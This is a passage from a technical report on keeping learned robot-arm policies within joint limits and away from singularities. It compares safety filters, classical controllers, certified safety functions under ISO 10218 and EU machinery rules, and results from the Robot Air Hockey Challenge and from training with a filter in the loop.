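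That requirement may also help the policy learn. Aljalbout and colleagues attributed disrupted learning to their rate limiter's dependence on earlier commands. Each curve from the crane's generator depends only on the joint's position and speed at the start of the step, and the policy observes both.

The policy controlled three of the crane's seven joints. Alizadeh Kolagar and colleagues plot successful runs that stay within the limits but give no success rate, and they have not tested the method on a real machine.

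### Predictability and transfer between robots

Engineers have used damped least squares since 1986 and can calculate, before switching the robot on, how fast it will move a joint, but no comparable calculation exists for a neural network. A classical controller also uses the arm's exact geometry, which a policy would have to learn from data, and retraining the policy doesn't change the controller's behaviour.

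Separating the policy from the controller also makes the policy easier to move between robots. An engineer replaces the Jacobian and joint limits in the controller, and the policy continues to output hand motions. This fits the finding by Feng and colleagues that hand actions worked better when one policy had to control two different arms. But a hand motion that is feasible on one arm may not be feasible on another. If it brings the new arm close to a singularity, the controller can only slow down, deviate from the commanded motion or stop.

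Soleymanzadeh, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators*. They argue that generalist policies struggle in cluttered spaces primarily because they depend on separate modules for low-level planning and control. They favour learned planners that would work across many settings, but acknowledge that current ones often fail in unfamiliar settings and are hard to verify. KADP's results in the cabinet suggest a narrower cause. The hand-pose policy failed because its commands did not specify the arm's posture, and specifying it solved most of the problem with a classical solver still in place.

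### When the arm does not do what the policy commanded

A more serious problem with every controller of this kind is that the executed motion differs from the commanded one near a limit. The arm may then reach a state that is not in the policy's training data, where the policy's next command is less reliable.

Yu and colleagues observed a simple version of this. When the hand came too close to the edge of a box, the QP blocked the downward motion, but the policy often kept commanding similar motions instead of lifting the hand to try again, so the arm avoided a collision but failed the task. The team suggests giving the policy a signal when the QP has intervened, backing the arm up along its recent path, or adding demonstrations of retries.

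Spalter and colleagues varied how many of the eleven points in each corrected path the robot executed before querying the policy again, running 20 episodes per setting with the block directly in the way. With four points, the arm never completed the task. With five it succeeded in 70% of episodes, and with six to eight in 90% to 95%. With nine points, 20% of episodes ended in a collision, and with all eleven, 15% did. The same policy and QP can therefore fail completely or almost always succeed, depending on how many points the robot executes between queries. With four points, the arm may have run out of time rather than failed because of unfamiliar states, since episodes took 47 seconds on average with five points and 16 seconds with eight.

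A test of KADP without its kinematic constraint gives the closest measurement of the gap itself. The full method adds the diffusion noise in joint space, so its predicted points match real postures and the gap is almost zero. Without the constraint, the solver had to close the average gap of 2.1 mm mentioned earlier, and success was 4.3 percentage points lower. The constraint also affects how the policy learns, so the gap may not account for the whole difference. Near a singularity the gap can be far larger than 2 mm, and none of these studies measured its effect on a policy there.

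In tests of J-PARSE, Guptasarma and colleagues moved the simulated PUMA's target slowly so that it wouldn't get too far ahead when the arm slowed near a singularity. They note that a human operator would adapt to the slower arm. A policy that outputs several seconds of motion at once can't adapt until its next observation, and even then, its training data may not have included examples of the arm lagging behind.

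Developers can reduce the mismatch by using the same controller during training. The diffusion policy that ran with J-PARSE learned from demonstrations recorded through J-PARSE, so any slowdowns near singularities were part of its data. The crane policy trained with its trajectory generator in the loop. But a policy trained this way learns how one controller behaves on one arm, which makes it harder to transfer to another robot.

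## Relying on the robot's certified safety functions

The methods described so far are all meant to keep the policy's actions, or the resulting motion, within the arm's limits. Engineers who install robots in factories assume that the program moving the arm might command any motion at any time. To protect people, they rely on separate parts of the control system and on safeguards around the robot, such as fences, door switches and light curtains.

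This practice is much older than learned policies. DGUV, the German statutory accident insurance body, explains in its guide *Industrial robots* that the task program, which makes the robot do its job, normally doesn't meet the requirements for safety-related controls. An independent two-channel system therefore supervises it, and the channels compare their data to detect a fault in either one. A learned policy can replace the task program without changing this arrangement, and developers can retrain the policy as often as they like, provided nobody's safety depends on how it behaves.

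The accident record supports this approach. *Updates to ISO 10218-2 & -2:2011* (Nelson Shea, 2022) presents German figures for 2011 to 2018, when the use of industrial robots grew rapidly. Each year, robot accidents kept between 72 and 170 people off work for at least three days and killed at most two, with no upward trend. But nearly all those robots must have repeated fixed programs, which the people around them could learn to anticipate. A learned policy removes that predictability, even if the fences and monitors work as well as before.

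### What the safety functions monitor

In machinery standards, a safety function is a control function whose failure could immediately increase the risk to people. DGUV lists the ones that most robot manufacturers offer:

- a monitored speed limit, usually measured where the tool attaches;
- a limit on the region of space the arm may enter;
- a limit on the range of each joint;
- a monitored standstill, which detects movement after a stop;
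- monitored braking.

These functions need little computation. A joint-range limit compares a joint reading with a fixed number. A speed monitor can compute the hand's velocity as J(q)q̇, which doesn't require inverting the Jacobian, so it works as well at a singularity as anywhere else.

ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by how rarely they fail dangerously, using five performance levels from a (lowest) to e (highest). A designer determines the required level from how severe the injury could be, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. If the injury could be permanent, exposure is rare and avoidance is hardly possible, the required level is d.

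ISO 10218 is the central standard for industrial robots. Its previous edition, from 2011, generally required level d with a Category 3 structure, in which no single fault may disable the function. The revision sets a level for each function. The table lists some of the levels from the draft that Nelson Shea, a compliance officer at the manufacturer Universal Robots, presented in 2022.

| Function | Required level in the 2022 draft |
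|---|---|
| Software limits on the arm's range of motion | d |
| Reduced or monitored speed | d |
| Protective stop, triggered for example by a light curtain | d |
| Speed and separation monitoring | d |
| Power and force limiting | d |
| Emergency stop | c |
| Normal stop | a |
| Enabling external control | a |

A policy usually runs on a separate computer and sends commands through an external interface. The function that enables external control needs to meet only the lowest level, which makes sense if the level d functions restrict the arm's motion regardless of what controls it.

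The draft's list contains no function for singularities. The published European edition, CEN's *Robotics* (2025), has an annex that matches its clauses to the legal requirements they help to meet. Under the safety and reliability of control systems, the annex lists the clauses on stopping, speed monitoring and motion limits, among others, but not the clause on singularities. The controller's response to a singularity therefore appears to be ordinary control behaviour with no required performance level.

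### How the singularity requirement developed

The standards do contain a requirement for singularities, but it was written to protect the person programming the robot. Fryman (2002), in *New Thinking in Machinery Safeguarding Strategy*, explains its origin in the US standard R15.06-1999. To teach a robot its path, a person stood inside the fence with the drives on and steered the arm with a handheld pendant. Near a singularity, the arm could move in ways the person hadn't commanded, and parts of the arm could exceed the safe slow speed while the tool point stood still.

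The 1999 standard therefore required the robot to stop before correcting for a singularity, notify the operator and wait for a specific response. The operator could then choose another point or step out of the way. The requirement applied only in teaching mode.

The next major US edition, R15.06-2012, adopted the international text of 2011. It defined a singularity by a Jacobian of less than full rank instead of by aligned axes. ANSI's *Robot Singularity (Not the Type You're Thinking of)* summarises the edition's requirements for manual reduced-speed mode and for hand guiding, in which a person leads the arm directly. The controller had to stop the arm and give a warning before the arm passed through or corrected for a singularity during coordinated motion, in which the joints move together to guide the robot's hand. The summary also lists an audible or visible warning while the arm moves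 at a set speed, presumably as an alternative to stopping.

The 2012 edition made an exception where the controller could handle the singularity without hazardous motion. Damped least squares might qualify because it limits joint speeds, though the arm may then stall.

The current international edition is ISO 10218-1:2025, *Robotics — Safety requirements*. Clause 5.2.3 covers singularities as part of the requirements for controls, clause 7.5.8 covers what the instruction handbook has to include about them, and clause 5.7 covers limits on the robot's motion. A buyer has to check the full text, which ISO sells, to find out whether clause 5.2.3 still applies only to manual modes. According to ANSI, the 2025 US edition incorporates the international text and adds a part on the use of robot cells. In Europe, national standards that conflict with ISO 10218-1:2025 have to be withdrawn by March 2027.

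### A policy in automatic mode

Under the 1999 and 2012 rules, a policy that drives the arm in automatic mode gets no stop or warning at a singularity. This is reasonable for a programmed robot, because an engineer has already run the path slowly and removed any bad passages, and the safeguards must be closed or active before automatic operation starts. A learned policy still has the safeguards, but it has no fixed path to check. It may first approach a singularity in production, at full speed, even after thousands of runs that never came near one.

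A closed fence keeps people safe, but the arm can still hit its fixtures, drop a part or stall. None of the certified safety functions is designed to prevent these failures.

Without a fence, protection depends on functions that allow people and robots to share a space. KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots* lists three in the revised standard. Hand-guided control lets a person lead the arm. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot as someone approaches, and power and force limiting restricts how hard it can press or strike. A policy acting on its own would rely on the last two. Both have to account for the whole arm, because near a singularity the rest of the arm may move faster than the hand.

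Developers often stand beside the arm while they test a new policy. In manual reduced-speed mode, according to DGUV's guide, the arm is limited to 250 mm/s and moves only while the developer holds an enabling switch in its middle position. Releasing the switch or squeezing it harder stops the arm. Fryman explains that the switch has three positions because many frightened people tighten their grip instead of letting go. The earlier edition of ISO 10218 allowed the manufacturer to omit safety-rated speed monitoring and rely on the switch alone if the risk assessment permitted it, which made safety depend heavily on the person's reaction time.

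### Why a limit on hand speed can miss a fast elbow

A hand-speed limit may reveal little about joint motion, as the two-link arm shows. Suppose its joints have the Franka Research 3's limits of 2.62 rad/s and 10 rad/s². The elbow starts at rest with a bend of 24°, straightens, and bends 24° the other way, while the shoulder turns to keep the hand on one line. This motion results when an IK solver switches from elbow-up to elbow-down.

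The whole movement takes about 0.6 s if we ignore jerk limits. The hand moves out 4 cm and back at no more than 0.23 m/s, so a monitor set to 0.25 m/s doesn't react. Meanwhile, the elbow moves about 42 cm and reaches 1.3 m/s, more than five times the monitored limit. A person next to the elbow would have about half a second to notice the motion and let go of an enabling switch.

On a seven-joint arm, the elbow can swing while the hand doesn't move at all, and a monitor on the hand then measures zero.

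In its manual *Singularity*, Universal Robots advises users to set safety limits on the speed and acceleration of the elbow joint. Limiting the speed of the elbow as a point in space would also work. If the two-link arm's elbow could move at no more than 250 mm/s, the same flip would take at least 1.7 s.

Such a limit has little effect in manual mode, where the hand already moves slowly, but it can slow production considerably. If the elbow is held to 250 mm/s, a stretched two-link arm that turns only its shoulder can move its hand sideways at no more than 500 mm/s. An engineer may therefore want different limits for different modes, or a limit that applies only when a person is near.

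### Using range limits to exclude singularities

A safety-rated limit on a joint's range could keep the arm out of some singularities. To avoid the one at a straight elbow, the engineer would forbid small bends. But if the monitor stops the arm only when a joint crosses its limit, the limit must be set early enough to leave room for braking, which takes about 20° for the Franka's elbow at full speed. Keeping the bend above 10° therefore means triggering the stop at 30°. On the two-link arm, this shortens the 2 m reach by about 7 cm, compared with less than 1 cm if the arm could use every bend down to 10°.

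Safety-rated boundaries on where the arm can move can also help. Universal Robots advises users to arrange equipment so that the arm doesn't have to reach beyond its recommended workspace, and to keep tasks out of the central cylinder above and below the base. A boundary could enforce both limits, but it would have to apply to the right part of the arm, because a long tool can be outside the cylinder while the wrist is inside it.

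The wrist singularity is harder to exclude because, according to the manual, it limits the arm's motion regardless of workspace. The company suggests laying out the task so that the wrist joints don't align, or mounting the tool at an angle. An engineer can confirm that this worked for a fixed program by running it, but a policy chooses the hand's orientation anew each time, so a better layout makes alignment less likely without ruling it out.

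Range limits have been part of the US standard since well before learned policies. The 1999 edition required manufacturers to provide for an adjustable mechanical stop on the axis with the largest movement, and for mechanical or other limiting devices on the next two. These devices had to work independently of the task program and were meant to reduce the space that needed fencing, so they restrict the arm's large movements and usually leave the wrist free.

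### What controllers do near a singularity

The robot's ordinary controller sits between the policy and the safety functions, and its response to a singularity differs by manufacturer, as with the xArm, Kinova Gen3 and Franka Research 3 controllers described earlier. Universal Robots warns that its arm may stop, or move very suddenly and fast, as it approaches or leaves a singularity (the stall and speed spike from the first section). Under its manual, the user is responsible for making sure that neither endangers anyone.

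A policy that works on one brand of arm can fail on another at the same hand pose, even if the two arms have similar shapes. Moving a policy to another robot requires checking both the new arm's reach and how its controller behaves near singularities.

The choice of interface can also bypass the controller's singularity handling. Many policies run their own IK solver on an external computer and stream joint positions or velocities to the robot. The robot's controller then has no hand command to convert and no need to check the Jacobian, so it treats a speed spike from the external solver like any other joint command. Only limits on joint speed and acceleration can catch the spike. The 2012 requirement has a similar gap, even in manual mode, because it applies only to coordinated motion.

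A certified function intervenes by stopping the arm, and DGUV describes three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, category 1 brakes under power and then cuts it, and category 2 brakes and leaves the power on. Category 2 is acceptable for a protective stop only if the standstill is safely monitored. The standards let the manufacturer decide whether the arm stays on its path while braking. If the joints brake independently, the hand of a nearly straight arm may swing off its path, as it did when the elbow reached its limit and the shoulder kept moving.

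After the stop, the arm is still close to the singularity. When an operator restarts the policy, the policy receives almost the same input as before and will often output almost the same action, which can trigger another stop. To avoid repeated stops, the operator can move the arm away joint by joint, or separate software can return it to a known posture.

Frequent stops can themselves become a safety problem. Fryman warns that an operator who sees a stop as an obstacle to the job will try to defeat it. A policy that often reaches the monitored limits gives operators a reason to loosen them or bypass a safeguard. This is the best argument for combining certified functions with a safety filter or a suitable classical controller. Either one prevents most unnecessary stops and needs no performance level as long as people remain safe when it fails.

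### Manufacturer, integrator and policy

ISO 10218 divides responsibility between two parties. Part 1 covers the robot, which ISO treats as an incomplete machine. Part 2 covers the robot application, which includes the robot, its gripper, the workpieces, the task program and the surrounding equipment. The integrator is the company that combines these into a working machine.

Manufacturers have to meet the standard's levels for the safety functions in Part 1 and can't use a risk assessment to justify lower ones. According to KAN, integrators can either use the levels listed in Part 2 or derive their own from a risk assessment that uses the standard's risk parameters and thresholds.

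Part 1 also divides robots into two classes, with much lower requirements for the safety functions of Class I robots. In Nelson Shea's account of the draft, a robot belongs to Class I only if its moving parts weigh less than 10 kg and it can't exert more than 50 N or move faster than 250 mm/s. The manufacturer has to meet these thresholds without any limiting functions, so a strong arm can't qualify by running slowly. All other robots are in Class II, which would include a Franka Research 3, whose hand may move at 3 m/s, and any full-size industrial arm.

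A policy replaces the task program, so the integrator is mainly responsible for assessing its hazards. For a fixed program, the integrator can consider the paths the arm will follow and the objects it will carry. For a policy that responds to written instructions, a cautious assessment has to include every posture that the certified limits permit and every object within reach. A speed limit that is adequate for carrying a foam block may be too high for a knife. If the assessment instead assumes that the policy stays in one region or handles only certain objects, people's safety again depends on the policy, and retraining could invalidate the assessment.

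Many intended uses of learned policies fall outside ISO 10218-1, which covers workplaces that exclude the public, including factories, laboratories and warehouses. It doesn't apply to household robots, healthcare robots or service robots in public places. A developer who trains a policy on an industrial arm and later deploys it in a home can't rely on the standard there.

### The European Machinery Regulation

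The European Union's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, will replace the 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. Machinery placed on the market before then must comply with the directive, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the Regulation as better suited to new technologies than the directive because it addresses software, autonomous systems and artificial intelligence. The annex to the European edition of ISO 10218-1 refers to the old directive, so it doesn't by itself show that a robot meets the new Regulation.

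Annex I of the Regulation lists safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning among the products whose conformity an independent body must assess. This could apply to a neural network that detects people and stops the arm, but it doesn't apply to a policy that only performs the task, because it provides no safety function. It is less clear whether a network whose parameters stay fixed after training counts as self-evolving.

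According to KAN, the final drafts of the robot standard, ISO 10218, also did not support self-developing AI in safety functions. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to limit learning to the task program and to build the safety functions from conventional, fixed software.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council changed the rules for AI in machinery through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Machinery with high-risk AI would have come under both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act, but the amendment removes machinery from the direct application of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI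 Act to show that they comply.

The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component. Under its recital 7, an AI system fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, but not if it is intended solely for automation, performance optimisation or convenience. On this reading, a learned filter sold to prevent collisions with people would be a safety component, but a manipulation policy isn't one just because it moves a heavy arm.

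Ståhl and Romani (2026) object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that the changes leave workers' protection uncertain until 2028, because standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. They also fear that narrowing the definition further could exclude critical systems such as AI-supported braking. In their example, a forklift's AI fails to recognise a person, the emergency brake doesn't engage, and no record shows why.

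The classification is most uncertain for a robot arm policy trained both to do the task and to keep away from people. Its provider could describe it as automation and leave protection to the robot's certified safety functions. This is consistent with the industrial approach only if the integrator doesn't rely on the policy to avoid people when choosing speed limits or deciding to omit a fence.

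## Where the approaches disagree: guarantees on real arms, lost reach and task success

The methods in the previous sections can work together, but researchers disagree on three points: whether a proof of safety holds on a real arm, whether an arm should ever enter a singularity, and whether correcting a policy's actions makes it worse at its task. Much of the evidence comes from drones, simple simulations and air hockey rather than ordinary manipulation.

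### Do the guarantees hold on real hardware?

Liu and colleagues prove that ATACOM keeps constraint violations bounded as long as the model's error is bounded. Tölle and colleagues ran Octo behind an ATACOM layer on a real air hockey table and report that the layer strictly enforced the constraints, which they take as evidence that it tolerates modelling errors. They give no violation counts for the real table. Yu and colleagues are more cautious about their QP, writing that its protection depends on a correct model of the safe region, accurate estimates of the robot's state and correct geometric parameters.

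For an arm, the error caused by a false assumption is often easy to estimate. Most proofs assume continuous control, but a real controller holds each command until the next update. Suppose the hand is 1 m from the shoulder, the shoulder turns at 1.5 rad/s, and the hand is moving parallel to the face of a fixture on the shoulder's side. In a barrier condition computed at that instant, the hand's speed toward the fixture is zero. But the hand moves on a circle, so before the next update it gets closer to the fixture by 0.45 mm at 50 updates per second, 5 mm at 15, and 4.5 cm at 5. The error grows with the square of the interval, which is a good reason to run the safety layer faster than the policy.

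Delay makes the controller act on old readings. In 40 ms, a joint turning at 1.48 rad/s moves another 3.4°. Under the joint-limit barrier q̇ ≤ γ(q_max − q), a joint that follows the boundary still stops short of its limit if γ times the delay is less than 1/e, or about 0.37. With a 40 ms delay, γ can be at most about 9 per second. Above that, the joint overshoots its limit, but only slightly if γ is just over the bound.

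Wrong kinematic parameters affect some constraints much more than others. If the model makes both links of the two-link arm 1% too short, the hand at full stretch is 2 cm farther out than the filter computes. Joint limits don't depend on link lengths, and neither does the elbow singularity, which occurs when the elbow is straight. Link-length errors should therefore weaken guarantees about collisions more than guarantees about joint limits and singularities. An error in a joint's zero position, however, affects all three.

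Heavy payloads and tracking errors are harder to allow for. If a payload halves a joint's available deceleration, the stopping distance doubles. A fixed margin can cover tracking error if an engineer has measured the largest error under load.

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) used a filter that looks for a safe trajectory a short time ahead. Its guarantee requires the difference between the predicted and actual state to stay below a known bound. The largest difference on their real drone was 0.127, but they set the bound at 0.052, the mean plus three standard deviations, because there were many outliers. They also let the filter violate constraints with a penalty, so that it always had a solution. Both choices are sensible engineering, but they mean the guarantee doesn't cover every case the researchers measured.

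### The Robot Air Hockey Challenge

*A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) describes the broadest comparison of methods under explicit arm constraints, a competition held at NeurIPS 2023. Teams controlled a simulated seven-joint KUKA iiwa 50 times a second. They had only an idealised simulator and one evaluation a day. The organisers scored them in a modified version with lost observations, disturbances and an inaccurate robot model.

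Of the 35 constraints, 14 limited joint positions, 14 limited joint speeds, five kept the mallet inside the table's edges and within 2 cm of the correct height, and two kept the elbow and wrist above the table. None concerned singularities. In each episode of up to 500 steps, a team received three penalty points for violating the mallet constraints, two for exceeding joint position limits and one for exceeding joint speed limits, plus 0.5 to 2 points for computing too slowly.

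In the qualifying round, each team played 1,000 episodes of each of three tasks: hitting the puck into the goal, defending, and moving the puck to a good position. The table shows success rates for selected entries and the penalty points from each entry's worst task.

| Entry | Main method | Hit | Defend | Prepare | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AiRLIHockey | Optimal control with learned prediction | 54.9% | 84.5% | 90.3% | 327.5 |
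| Air-HocKIT | Several PPO policies with shaped rewards | 52.2% | 79.0% | 68.6% | 341.0 |
| SpaceR | Model-based reinforcement learning, with IK | 14.4% | 47.8% | 47.8% | 221.0 |
| RL3_polimi | Reinforcement learning and learned rules | 22.7% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 920.0 |
| Organisers' planner | Planning and optimisation | 12.8% | 25.4% | 66.3% | 352.5 |
| Organisers' ATACOM policy | Reinforcement learning with ATACOM | 18.4% | 36.1% | 30.1% | 33.0 |

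The organisers classified a penalty score of up to 500 as deployable, a lenient standard that an entry could meet even if it broke a joint position limit in a quarter of its episodes. ATACOM had about a tenth of the winner's penalty points but also a much lower success rate. Another team had no penalty points but never scored a goal, so a low violation count means little without the success rate.

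AiRLIHockey also won the tournament, with 11 wins in 11 games. Its planner explicitly accounted for joint and hand constraints, but it still received 54 to 78 penalty points in every game, above the tournament's limit of 45 for deployable systems. In their retrospective, Liu and colleagues conclude that policies trained with penalties can be safe in familiar situations but may fail catastrophically in unfamiliar ones, and that teams with more engineered components, such as IK and trajectory interpolation, complied better. The results broadly favour prior knowledge of the robot, though Air-HocKIT came close to the winner with PPO and carefully designed rewards. There were too few teams, with too much variation in robotics experience, to isolate the effect of any one method from the ranking.

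After the tournament, the organisers ran the top three entries on real arms, and every team performed considerably worse than in simulation. Observing, computing and executing an action took about 40 ms, a delay the policies had not been trained with, and motions that were reasonable in simulation could become unsafe. The organisers therefore added another safety layer that checked each action for collisions with the table, checked whether the arm could reach the requested speed and acceleration, and used IK to correct the mallet's height. This layer could correct small errors but not large ones or fast vertical motion, mainly because of the robot's physical limits.

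The hardware also had to absorb some of the error. The mallet had a foam core and hung from a rod with a gas spring, so it could press into the table without damage. When the mallet flipped over, the safety layer lifted it and returned the arm to its starting posture.

Smooth motion can also conflict with safety in this system. If the next command was late, the arm continued at constant velocity for up to 80 ms to avoid a jerk. At its speed limit, joint 1 would travel nearly 7° in that time. Kiemel and Kröger's reserve braking trajectory stops the arm instead.

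Liu and colleagues write that their modified simulator closely predicts real performance, but they publish no success rates or violation counts from the real games, so readers can't check this. In simulation, an inaccurate arm model hardly affected success, because the tracking controller corrected most of the error. Losing sight of the puck and disturbances to its motion affected success much more. However, the comparison did not measure how often the arm broke its limits.

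The evidence for ATACOM is stronger in the 3,000 episodes of training on a real robot described earlier, where violations stayed close to zero. Together, these results suggest that a guaranteed limit holds on hardware only to within a margin of error, which an engineer has to measure.

An experiment to settle the dispute would run one filtered policy on one arm and vary the update rate, delay, payload and assumed link lengths one at a time. Independent sensors would record the closest approach to each limit, for comparison with the violation the theory predicts. If none of 3,000 independent runs exceeded the predicted bound, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of runs would exceed it under those conditions, but we would learn little about other payloads or tasks.

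### Stay out of singularities or pass through them?

Forghani, Kurtz, Morton and their colleagues put a barrier around singularities so that the arm can always move in every direction. Guptasarma and colleagues object that this rules out useful postures. Their method, J-PARSE, lets the arm enter a singularity slowly and leave it again.

How much workspace a barrier removes depends on the measure and the threshold, and no published study appears to report the loss for a real arm. On the two-link arm, if the elbow's bend must stay between θ and 180° − θ, the hand can reach a ring with cos θ times the original area. The table compares three margins, ignoring other joint limits. The last column gives the highest combined joint speed that a hand speed of 0.1 m/s could require.

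| Margin | Permitted elbow bend | Reach lost | Area lost | Highest joint speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulability index at least 0.1 | 5.7° to 174.3° | 2.5 mm | 0.5% | 2.2 rad/s |
| Elbow at least 30° from straight or folded | 30° to 150° | 7 cm | 13% | 0.43 rad/s |
| Smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ at least 0.1 | 42° to 162° | 13 cm | 15% | 0.32 rad/s |

At the elbow, a margin just wide enough to keep joint speeds within a typical limit barely reduces the arm's reach. The loss becomes serious only if the designer wants the joints to move slowly everywhere, or needs a wide margin because the arm brakes slowly. Lost reach is therefore a weaker objection to exclusion at the elbow than it first appears, though losing 2.5 mm still matters if the part is at the very edge of the arm's reach.

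The wrist is different because the margin there removes orientations. Suppose the tool points along the axis of joint 6, and the barrier keeps that axis at least 10° away from the forearm's. This excludes less than 1% of all directions in which the tool could point, but they are the directions in line with the forearm, which a robot might need to push a drawer shut or drill straight ahead. An engineer can mount the tool at an angle, but this only moves the excluded cone to other tool directions. A single percentage for lost workspace would not show which directions are lost.

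A barrier also prevents the two-link arm from switching between elbow-up and elbow-down. This makes its motion more predictable and prevents the fast elbow flip from the previous section. But if the arm starts a task in the wrong posture, the task may become impossible halfway through, and training without the barrier doesn't teach a policy to choose the right posture.

The main drawback of passing through a singularity is that the arm backs out slowly. With the J-PARSE settings used earlier, an arm whose elbow is bent by 1° needs about 0.6 s to reach 10° when the policy commands the hand inward at 100 mm/s. In that time the hand moves back only 7.5 mm, instead of the nearly 60 mm commanded. An arm at the edge of the first margin in the table could reach the commanded speed in about 0.2 s if its joints accelerated at 10 rad/s². This difference is important if a person's hand is approaching,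 but hardly matters if the arm is fenced off with nobody inside.

The hardware evidence favours controlled passage. Guptasarma and colleagues tested J-PARSE on two real arms and used it with a learned policy, while the tests of singularity barriers described earlier were all done in simulation. But J-PARSE's proof doesn't cover joint limits or collisions, so those tests don't show that passage is safe when other constraints are active. On present evidence, a narrow margin around the elbow and shoulder singularities is the better default. Controlled passage suits tasks that need an aligned wrist or full reach and have no people nearby.

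Much of the missing evidence could come from existing joint-angle recordings of fine manipulation, such as those from ALOHA. Researchers could use them to compute the share of frames, and of complete demonstrations, that each margin would rule out. A robot test could then run the same policy with a barrier, damped least squares and J-PARSE in turn, on tasks at full reach, with the wrist aligned, and with an obstacle that forces a retreat. The test would need to record task success, joint speeds, the length of every stall and the time the hand takes to back away.

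### When constraints conflict or the policy gets stuck

The third dispute is over how a filter affects the policy. Critics argue that it blocks actions the task needs, leads the robot into unfamiliar states and makes learning harder. Supporters answer that collisions also ruin tasks, and that a policy can learn to work with its filter.

A filter can face constraints that it can't satisfy together. With joint-speed commands, joint-limit and singularity barriers can't conflict with each other, because an arm that starts inside its limits can satisfy them all by standing still. A moving obstacle can create a conflict. If a wide object pushes outward against the hand of the two-link arm, the obstacle barrier requires the hand to move outward, but the singularity barrier may keep the elbow from straightening. If the obstacle is a person, relaxing the singularity margin is clearly better than relaxing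 the obstacle barrier, provided the arm has any reach left.

A filter can also block an action when there is no conflict, because it makes the smallest correction and doesn't plan a different route. If a joint is at its stop and the policy commands it further, the filter holds it still. Reaching the target might require the arm to back away and turn its wrist the other way, which no small correction would produce.

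Once the arm has stopped, a deterministic policy tends to repeat the blocked action, as it does after a protective stop, and the arm stays stuck. A policy that samples its actions may eventually escape, but if one sample in a hundred frees the arm and the robot queries the policy twice a second, the average wait is 50 seconds. In Yu and colleagues' digging task, many trials near the edge of the box failed whether the arm hit the edge or the QP stopped it.

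Such failures don't mean that filters lower success overall. In dim light, the same QP raised the full model's success rate from 56% to 64% with the bottles and from 68% to 72% with the buried object. These gains of four and two trials out of 50 are weak evidence of a benefit, but they show no sign of harm. Tölle and colleagues attribute ATACOM's slight gain in their easiest π0 task to the gripper lining up better when it didn't hit the table. A filter's effect on success seems to depend on whether the actions it blocks would have failed anyway.

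### Training with the filter in the loop

One way to reduce the conflict is to train the policy with the filter already in place. *Safety Filtering While Training* tests this with a small drone that has to fly a figure of eight. The permitted space was 5% smaller than the figure, so perfect tracking was impossible without breaking a constraint. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained PPO policies with five random seeds per setting. For policies trained with the filter, they reduced the reward by

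α‖u − u_safe‖²

where u is the policy's action, u_safe is the filter's corrected action and α sets the price of a correction. These policies also started each episode from a state the filter had verified as safe. The table gives the results in simulation, where the highest possible return is 250.

| Training | Return with the filter | Return without it | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
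| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| With the filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| With the filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| With the filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |

Training with the filter improved the filtered policy by 7% over plain training but by only 2% over training with a well-chosen penalty, and results varied by about 14 points within each setting. A much clearer benefit was that violations almost disappeared during training. On a real drone, with five flights per setting, return rose by 20% over plain training and 1.5% over training with the penalty. Each simulated training step took about five times as long with the filter, though the policies needed fewer steps.

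The column without the filter shows how strongly a policy can come to depend on it. When the penalty for corrections was small, the policies that performed best with the filter failed almost completely without it. A larger penalty removed most of this dependence and reduced return only slightly. A policy controlling an arm could become dependent in the same way. If a filter always brakes the joint in time, the policy does not need to learn to slow down before a joint stop, and it may hit the stop if someone later disables the filter or sets it for another robot.

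*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of correcting an action. Replacement discards an unsafe action and executes a safe one, chosen at random or by a backup controller. Projection executes the nearest safe action, as most of the filters in this report do. Masking lets the policy choose only among safe actions. For continuous actions, the paper's version of masking rescales the policy's output onto the permitted range, much as Kiemel and Kröger do for joint accelerations.

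The team tested each method with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds, on a pendulum and on a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane. No corrected policy violated a constraint. The table gives the average reward on the drone task for three of the algorithms, without a penalty for corrections. Values closer to zero are better. TD3 is another standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

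| Method | PPO, continuous actions | PPO, discrete actions | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |
| Replacement, random safe action | −0.39 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| Projection | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

Every correction method produced a far better policy than training without correction when actions were continuous, but with discrete actions the uncorrected policy did best and had learned to avoid violations by itself. Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement because it performed best on average, but the ranking of methods changes with the algorithm, so their result is a weak reason to avoid projection on an arm.

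They also identify two practical problems with projection. Small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation without a solution, so the controller needed a fallback. The nearest safe action also usually lies on the boundary of the safe set, which leaves fewer safe actions at the next step, and hardly any may remain after several unsafe proposals in a row. For an arm, projecting to a point slightly inside the boundary would leave more room to brake.

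Penalising corrections often helped. With discrete PPO and projection, the penalty cut the share of steps that needed a correction from 46% to 2% and raised the reward from −0.34 to −0.24. With another algorithm, SAC, the share fell only from 52% to 49%. Results also depended on which action the algorithm recorded. When continuous PPO recorded the replacement action instead of its own proposal, 86% of its actions still needed replacing after training. PPO assumes that its data come from the current policy, and recording replacements breaks that assumption.

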